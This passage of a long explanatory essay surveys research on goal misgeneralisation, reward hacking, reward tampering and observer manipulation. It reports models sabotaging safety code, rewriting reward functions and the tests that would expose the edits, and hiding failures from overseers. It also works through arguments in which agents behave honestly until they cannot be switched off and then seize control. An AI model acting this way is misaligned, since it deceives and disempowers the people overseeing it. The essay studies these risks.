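Experiments now support the claim about caring. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

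The reward had been correct throughout training, so this was not a case of rewarding the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation*: in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but uses them in pursuit of something other than the intended goal. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other as a device following a fixed rule $d$:

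$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, so that its behaviour looks purposeful but has the wrong purpose.

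Another of their experiments resembles Yudkowsky's table. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices fit the training, and the agent's inductive bias happened to favour colour over shape. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were useless.

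Hibbard's comparison with a baby that comes to love its mother relies on this kind of learning, in which something that leads to reward becomes a goal itself. The experiment supports him to the extent that the trained agents hoarded keys as if they valued them. But what an agent comes to value depends on the circumstances of its training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. It doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that it could follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the bot, even though it could observe its own reward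 falling and would have scored better by standing still.

The same problem appears without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two letters and then works out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but the rule "ask at least one question before answering" fitted all ten samples as well as the rule "ask only when necessary".

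Their tree-cutting agent shows how an error can stay hidden until a machine becomes powerful, as Yudkowsky had predicted. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped so badly that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then became good enough to strip the land bare in most runs, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. The agent's own skill had created a situation its training had never covered, without any outside change to the conditions. It recovered because a few trees always grew back eventually. When the researchers switched off that minimum regrowth, the trees died out for good.

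More intelligence does not necessarily help, which counts against Hibbard's claim that his machine would be too clever to go wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a machine that plans with a model of the world and a learned model of reward. A better world model makes the machine less likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model also makes the machine more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

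More varied training helps. Randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the researchers had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough and proposes a different training objective.

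Suppose the coin lies at the right-hand end in 999 levels out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs right misses it in the other one. That agent averages 9.99 points, against 10 for an agent that goes to the coin, and training to maximise the average may well stop before removing such a small difference. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. The running agent's regret is 0 in 999 levels and 10 in the other. Training to minimise the worst expected regret would therefore concentrate on the one level where running right doesn't lead to the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when a system approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more resistant to it than standard training, although they didn't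 always find the policy that the theory requires.

This remedy works only if the exceptional level is available for training, with the correct reward attached. Hibbard's experts would have to think of molecular smiley faces, or of a machine that could generate such cases, before the finished system encountered them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have a badly specified goal and also misgeneralise from it. The experts would therefore have to check both the recogniser, which might learn the wrong concept of happiness, and the machine it rewards, which might learn to pursue something different again.

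### Whether reward becomes the goal at all

Yudkowsky and Hibbard both assumed that the machine would pursue whatever its recogniser rewarded. Alex Turner rejected this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), at least for policy gradient methods, which strengthen the computations that produced a rewarded action. He argued that reward shapes a network's computations, and that people mistake it for a description of what the network will pursue.

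Turner's example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so each reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour. By then training has given it many tendencies related to rubbish and none related to the button, so it has no particular reason to start acting to get the button pressed. Nobody would expect the robot to pursue blue walls just because the room had them, and Turner saw no better reason to expect it to pursue reward.

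Turner argued that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training rooms, for instance, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

If Turner is right, neither side's prediction follows from the design. A recogniser might give molecular smiley faces a very high score, but a machine that has never made one has never received that reward, and may have learned to care about something quite different. Likewise, a perfect recogniser of human happiness would not ensure that the machine cares about happy people. Builders would have to examine the trained machine to find out what it cares about.

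Turner's argument may not apply to Hibbard's proposal, because Turner exempts agents that explicitly calculate which action will bring the most reward. Hibbard's machine sounds more like that kind of agent than like the robot with the bin, since it was to forecast human happiness with a simulation of the world and use the forecasts as values. *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the argument fails even for policy gradient methods, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that runs its own learning algorithm. Turner has since conceded that he did not account for language models being trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about getting reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

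### What models learn from rewarded cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for the wrong thing. They started with a language model that had not yet had any safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail it. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

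The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. Half of its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

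The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Training rewarded the same kind of cheating in both versions. Under the original prompt, cheating was something a badly behaved assistant would do, and the model seems to have generalised from that, whereas the new prompt made cheating what the user had asked for.

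The researchers made cheating easier to learn by supplying the documents and picking vulnerable tasks, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. The comparison between the prompts is more informative. An observer who looked only at the actions and their rewards would have seen little difference between the two models, and could not have told which one was likely to sabotage her work.

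## When the agent takes control of the reward signal

The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained had cheated because cheating earned reward during training. An agent that plans ahead for reward might cheat without that experience. It could work out that the surest way to get a high reward is to control whatever delivers it. Researchers call this *reward tampering*, raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces or carries it. It can happen even if the observers judge perfectly and the agent has learned exactly what they want.

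### AIXI and the reward button

The simplest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what maximising reward amounts to with unlimited computing power.

Suppose AIXI's user has a button that sends it a reward of 1, and she presses it whenever AIXI does something useful. While the button is out of reach, AIXI does useful things to get her to press it. Once it controls a robot arm, it can put a brick on the button instead. The brick gets AIXI more reward, because the user sleeps, gets distracted and sometimes disapproves. She would also take the brick off, so AIXI now has a reason to keep her out of the room. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, credits Yudkowsky with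 an early version of this argument, in which AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

Daniel Dewey generalised the argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Builders can try to ensure that reward arrives only when people get what they want, but this relies on equipment and human habits, both of which a capable agent can change. Dewey concluded that such agents would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed replacing them with value learners, which learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start. Their designers must first specify what counts as evidence about that function.

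Hibbard's machine is vulnerable to the same problem. Its reward depends on what its cameras and microphones pick up, so screens showing happy faces could earn it as much reward as happy people. In the two-layer design, people's agreement also passes through equipment that the machine might control.

### The delusion box

Perhaps the fault lies in reward, and an agent with some other goal would behave better. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau tested this idea on four variants of AIXI. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), placed an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, between each agent and the world. If the world sends the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

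$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent itself writes as part of its action. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal as early as possible, judged from its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
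| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can predict perfectly |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about which world it is in | Avoids constant use of the box |

The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If honest behaviour brings an average reward of $\bar r$, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, and perhaps sooner. For $\bar r = 0.7$, that is about 77 per cent. Unlike a human drug user, the agent still thinks clearly, because it alters only the reward and continues to see everything else.

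The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if real success takes ten steps and a fake takes three, it uses the box once the chance that the fake will work exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. It receives no reward, but its goal is defined in terms of what it observes, so faking those observations satisfies the goal. Removing the reward therefore doesn't help unless the goal is also defined without reference to the agent's own inputs, as it is for Everitt and Hutter's utility maximiser.

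Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists taking control of its own inputs, since a program it wrote itself can't teach it much about the outside world. Ring and Orseau suggest that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI. That seems too generous, because although the agent behaves as its designers specified, the specification contains nothing about people, who would interest it mainly as a source of surprising observations.

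A reinforcement learner that feeds itself a constant reward of 1 might not be harmless. Ring and Orseau considered a case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The intact agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, so only a change to its code can lower its reward. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive unmodified.

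The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder time, because their fake observations hide the real dangers. The goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then turn on the box. (Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and the survival result rests on that special case.)

### A number on a box and a camera that reads it

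The delusion box assumes an agent that already knows how it can alter its inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask how an agent would come to see its reward as an input it can alter. They argue that a message about what people want always arrives together with the thing it reports, so the agent can't tell from past experience which of the two it is meant to pursue.

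Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures, without error, how good the world is. A camera reads the box, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent therefore has two hypotheses about where reward comes from, and they fit its experience equally well.

Suppose honest work gets the number on the box to 0.7. The agent could instead spend some of its working time covering the lens with a card that reads "1", and the number on the box would fall to 0.65.

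| | If reward is what the camera sees | If reward is what the box shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 0.65 |

If $p$ is the agent's probability for the camera hypothesis, covering the lens has the higher expected reward when

$$p + 0.65(1-p) > 0.7, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

So the agent can think the box hypothesis five times as likely as the other and still cover the lens.

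That calculation is for a single step. An agent with $N$ steps ahead of it can cover the lens once, see what reward arrives, and then stick with whichever action pays. Compared with honest work throughout, it gains $0.3N$ if the camera hypothesis is right and loses 0.05 if it is wrong, so the test is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{6N}.$$

With a thousand steps ahead, the agent would run the test even at odds of 1 in 6,000 for the camera hypothesis. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, so this agent would still run the test if the camera hypothesis took 12 bits more to describe than the box hypothesis. With only one step ahead, the limit is 2 bits.

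The computer passes on what the camera sees, so the card is certain to bring a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. The household robot wouldn't even need an experiment, because the quiz-show host's shout of "well done!" has already given it the evidence.

In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts suggested showing the agent the card during training and telling it that such rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the correction must also reach the agent as a signal, say from a second button. The agent can then believe that reward is whatever the camera records as long as nobody presses the second button. He granted that each exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and that enough of them might lead an agent to dismiss it. But a far-sighted agent can tolerate a lot of extra complexity, as the 12 bits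 show.

### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably kill everyone. Cohen restates the six assumptions behind this conclusion in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
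3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the goal people intended and against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. Experiments that distinguish the two hypotheses are possible and cost little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that an achievement is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
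6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if the game can be won.

The first four assumptions lead only to the agent putting a card over the camera lens. That would not be a catastrophe, because somebody would remove the card, so the last two assumptions matter. An agent that has accepted the camera hypothesis does best if nobody can ever remove the card. In an account for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is a tiny gain, but no other use of the energy would bring the agent any reward, and people need that energy to grow food.

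The agent also has a reason to wait before covering the lens. If it did so openly and people soon switched it off, it might collect a reward of 10, whereas a thousand steps of honest work would bring 700. It would therefore work honestly until it could cover the lens without being switched off, so years of good behaviour are weak evidence that it shares its users' goals.

The argument is weaker if the test itself could lead to a shutdown. Suppose this happens with probability $s$. When $N$ is large and $p$ is small, the test is worthwhile only if $s$ is below about $3p/7$, however long the agent's future is. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis one chance in a thousand, a 1-in-2,000 risk of being switched off would deter it. Close supervision could therefore undermine the fourth assumption. However, Cohen doubts that human operators could rule out every experiment that puts little reward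 at risk when the agent is much cleverer than they are, and an accident like the quiz show could reveal which hypothesis is true without an experiment.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which is loosely stated. Failing to prove that a machine can't take over the world is a poor reason to think that it can, especially if it can only print text for one person. Cohen partly accepts this. He has designed an agent that is confined to a sealed room with its operator and values only the reward it receives before the door opens, and he thinks a sound argument could rule out a takeover in that case.

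### Whether a trained system plans for reward

Most critics object to a much earlier step in the argument. Turner claims that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. This amounts to rejecting the first assumption, because a system that isn't trying to get reward has no reason to form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Another online essay, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes a similar objection, which a host of Hear This Idea explained with an example from dog breeding. If someone breeds only the best performer from each litter and never gives any dog a treat, the later dogs will be very good at the task, but none will be looking for treats.

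Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to find out what raises the score. It therefore has to treat the score as information about what it should do, which is what Cohen means by trying to get reward. Having learned that this strategy works in new games, the agent would consider using it in other settings too.

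This reply works well for agents that must discover their task from a signal they can see while they work, but it's weaker for a system that stops receiving reward when training ends, as most chatbots do. Cohen grants that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment, though he expects continual learning to be too useful for developers to give up. He also thinks a chatbot might come to treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as its score and then try to control the microphone.

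The hosts raised human evolution as a further counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate such cases and train against them in advance. He also says that many human drives, such as sexual attraction, are innate, so people are not pure reinforcement learners. But Turner's account of the brain already includes hard-wired reward circuits, so this second reply is weaker than Cohen claims.

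Other objections concern particular kinds of agent, and Cohen raises several himself. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably violate the third assumption, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. A short-sighted agent violates the fourth, since even a brief experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. A very pessimistic agent violates the second by avoiding anything new. Hosts also doubted the fifth and sixth, pointing out that large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed. They asked whether rival machines might restrain one another, but Cohen expects the machines to agree to secure all their rewards and exclude people.

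Tampering can also arise without planning. Around 1983, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which invented rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness, produced a rule that got the highest possible score by doing nothing except credit itself with other rules' successes. This required no model of where scores came from, because the system kept whatever scored well. The fix was to move part of the code to where the rules couldn't alter it.

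Learning agents can discover tampering by accident in the same way. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a toy world in which an ordinary trained agent learns to tamper with its reward. They propose current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function and so gains nothing by rewriting that function. Cohen objects that the agent could still falsify the function's inputs, as in the example of the card over the lens.

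### Tampering by language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward. They first trained it on a series of tasks in which cheating earned reward, starting with flattery, where it agreed with users' political views. In later tasks it could alter a checklist to hide work it hadn't done. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, a task it hadn't been trained on. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the flattery away, tampering became rarer but didn't stop.

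One trial in about 700 is a low rate, and the researchers had designed the earlier tasks to teach cheating. But training had not directly reinforced editing the reward, so the result counts against the expectation that a model will repeat only what was rewarded. It doesn't establish that the model had made reward its goal, because a general tendency to take shortcuts would produce the same 45 edits.

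By 2025, researchers were seeing models cheat without having been taught to. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that year by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code while working on programming and AI research tasks. Some found a ready-made answer in the task's files and submitted it. The same year, Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against a stronger program, and some tried to delete or modify that program. Cohen's chess agent would not try this because it has information only about the board. The language models had been trained on text about computers and could access the files of the computer running the game, so the simplicity of "win by playing well" was no longer a safeguard.

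In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Cohen's first assumption predicts that agents will investigate where their score comes from, which the dogs in the breeder's litter never do. But an agent can study the scorer or look for the answers to get a high mark on its current task without caring about the reward that trained it.

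## How an agent could gain by misleading or changing the observer

The scorer that the OpenAI agents investigated was a program. When the scorer is a person, an agent can raise its reward without touching any equipment, because the person's beliefs, moods and wishes also affect the score she gives. *Observer manipulation* means raising the reward by deceiving, flattering, pressuring or changing the observer instead of performing better. An engineer who checked the reward signal would find nothing wrong with it.

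An agent can gain by hiding what happened from the observer, swaying their judgement or changing their preferences. Suppose the household robot breaks a vase while its owner is out. It can bury the pieces in the dustbin so that she never finds out. It can show her the pieces but win her over with coffee, compliments and a confident explanation of why old vases crack. Or it can spend a year talking her out of caring about ornaments, so that later breakages no longer reduce its reward. Interfering directly with her brain would be a more extreme way to change her preferences.

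Hibbard counted on the happiness reward to keep machines from abusing their power to manipulate society, but his critics thought the reward would give machines a reason to abuse that power.

### Switching on the pleasure centres

In June 2006, on the SL4 mailing list, Robin Lee Powell told Hibbard that his machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard referred him to a 2005 essay in which he had tried to rule this out by making long-term satisfaction with life the target. Powell answered that the machine could just as well leave the "satisfaction centers" switched on.

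Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise someone in that condition as satisfied. He said they use the word for people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy good conversation, and that the machine would share this understanding. He asked why the machine would do something to people that Powell could plainly see they wouldn't want. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard thought the machine would also consider what people say, because their words and whole way of living express their emotions.

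This answer is reasonable as long as most people are unaltered. A woman who struggles against having an electrode implanted is clearly unhappy, and a good recogniser would give those minutes a low score. Once the electrode is working, she may say that she has never been so content. Her neighbours would disagree until they had electrodes too. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep relearning from people what satisfaction looks like, but once everyone had an electrode, everyone it could ask would call this satisfaction. Relearning therefore lets the machine gain by changing people, whereas a recogniser frozen before the operations would still score the result as a failure, provided it had learned the right concept.

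### Asking the programmers first

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine told to check with its programmers would describe its plan to fill the universe with smiley faces, learn that they hated it, and drop it. By Loosemore's account, Yudkowsky replied that the machine might first abduct the programmers and rewire their brains so that they said yes. Loosemore thought this was plainly illogical, because rewiring the programmers is itself an action, so a machine that checks before it acts would have to ask about that too.

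He was right about a rule that covers every action, including those that affect the people who give permission. But a reader suggested a way around even that rule. The machine could ask for permission to build tiny machines, tell the programmers that the tiny machines would make people happier, and then use them to take control of the programmers. It would have asked before acting, but the programmers would have agreed to a misleading description.

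Loosemore also argued that the machine would know that it could make mistakes, and would have overwhelming evidence that this plan was one. The reader answered that the plan involves no error in reasoning if it maximises what the programmers told the machine to maximise. Loosemore replied that his original argument had already dealt with this. His objection has force if the check limits which actions the machine may take, but if the machine is rewarded for getting approval, it has a reason to obtain approval by any means that works.

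### Steering what there is to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. It considers an agent that learns its reward function from people while already trying to maximise it. The people's answers affect how much reward the agent can get, so it has a reason to influence those answers.

In their model, a learning process $\rho$ takes the complete history $h$ of what the agent did and observed, and gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be some rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

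$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. If no such rule exists, the agent can influence the process.

A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy $\pi$ changes the average reward function that it can expect to end up with. It is unriggable if, from any point onward, the average

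$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every policy.

The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A banker's reward function yields 10 and a doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that his parents agree, but not which career they favour, the learning process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals the same fact. If he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", the process is riggable, because he chooses his reward function by choosing whom to ask.

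In a third version, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child expects even odds whichever parent he asks, so he can't rig the result. He can still influence it, because if his parents disagree, which one he asks determines his career.

Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, but an agent can sometimes influence an unriggable process and so manipulate it. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the odds of being rewarded for a white win are one half either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then deliberately loses.

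Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This result offers limited reassurance because the constructed process may use reward functions that nobody intended. In the third version of the career example, one such function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

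Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. In the earlier example of the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", suppose that asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function that the answer selects | Banker's | Doctor's |
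| Reward the child ends up with | 9 | 1 |

The child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father is better under both reward functions. An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses an action that is worse than another under every reward function.

The agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, an agent could walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent could ask either parent which career to pursue, and both would have said "doctor". Until it asked, the learning process gave the two careers even odds, so the money counted as worth 5. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but the correct value was −0.1. Loosemore's machine had to ask before acting. Without that rule, a machine that expects the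 answer "no" may do better by never asking.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. People can modify Hibbard's two-layer design in this way, because their current answers keep changing what counts as happiness. To make it uninfluenceable, the designers would have to settle far more in advance.

### Observers who see only part of what happens

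An agent can also profit from an observer whose preferences never change. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF with an observer who sees only some of what the agent does and fills in the rest by guesswork. If $\vec{s}$ is what really happened and $\vec{o}$ is what she saw of it, her evaluation is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}\,'),$$

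where $G$ is the true worth of a course of events by her own standards and $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability she gives to each explanation of what she saw. She overestimates the agent when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$ and underestimates it when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower. Standard RLHF trains the policy to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$.

Lang and colleagues define two resulting faults, each relative to some reference policy:

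- *Deceptive inflation*: the observer overestimates the agent more than she would under the reference policy, and its behaviour looks better to her.
- *Overjustification*: the observer underestimates the agent less than she would under the reference policy, but its behaviour is really worse.

"When Your AIs Deceive You: Challenges of Partial Observability in RLHF" proves that if the policy RLHF rates highest is worse than the truly best policy, and RLHF rates the best policy lower, then the top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intent to deceive, because training rewards whatever looks good.

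In the first example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ points because the observer minds a hidden failure more than an open one. She sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she believes with probability $p_H$ that the agent tried, failed and hid the error, and with probability $1 - p_H$ that it never tried.

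Take $r = 1$, $p_H = 0.5$ and an even chance that the installation succeeds.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True worth | Worth to the observer, judging by the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs everything | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A silent log looks worth $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$ to her, which is bad, but an openly logged failure is worth −4. Suppressing errors therefore looks best, at $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$, and RLHF trains the agent to do it. In general, hiding a failure looks better than logging it when

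$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so the observer can believe that a silent log probably conceals a failure and still reward the agent for hiding one.

The same reasoning applies when the alternative to hiding a failure is repairing the damage rather than reporting it. Suppose the household robot spills ink on the carpet. An evening with a clean carpet and dinner ready is worth 10 to the owner. Scrubbing out the ink leaves no time to cook, which makes the evening worth 6. Pulling a rug over the stain leaves time to cook, but a hidden stain makes the evening worth only 2. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rug hides a stain, she values what she sees at $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$. The robot gets 9.2 for hiding its mistake and 6 for fixing it. The robot does better by hiding the stain as long as she puts the chance of a hidden stain below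 50 per cent.

Greater suspicion causes a problem of its own. If the installation in the CUDA example succeeds only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1. An observer with $p_H = 0.9$ suspects that silence hides a failure, so she values stopping at −4.4. An attempt with full logging has a true value of −2.5, and she values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior is called overjustification, and it occurs in this example when success is unlikely enough that the agent shouldn't try (below one chance in three) and $p_H$ is above $5/(5+r)$.

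Too much trust can also leave work undone. In a second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install the NumPy package, worth another 5. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can switch on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the observer dislikes reading long logs and takes off a point. The chance of success is again even. If the observer is 90 per cent confident that silence means success, the agent is rated highest on average if it doesn't try to install NumPy, since stopping is worth 1 but looks worth 5.5. If she is only 10 per cent confident, it is rated highest if it tries with the detailed logging she dislikes. The agent switches from one policy to the other at 30 per cent confidence. In both cases the policy with the highest true value is to try with normal logging, but RLHF doesn't select it.

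The gap between appearance and reality would disappear if the observer knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. An owner who knows that her robot always covers stains with rugs would mark it down whenever a rug might be hiding one. Real observers don't know the policy and are watching the agent to find out how it behaves.

The learning algorithm could instead account for what the observer can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated observers in four cases where standard RLHF had not chosen the best policy. When the algorithm knew exactly what the observer assumed about the things she couldn't see, it found the best policy in three of the four cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA case with even odds. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the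 algorithm can't learn from the observer's choices how she values each. For a real person, the algorithm would also have to learn what she assumes about the things she can't see, which may differ between observers.

### Swaying the verdict

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent can't tell the observer what happened. This assumption leaves out much of what a chatbot can do to its observers, because its output consists almost entirely of telling people things. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's money and assures her that her investments are growing when they aren't.

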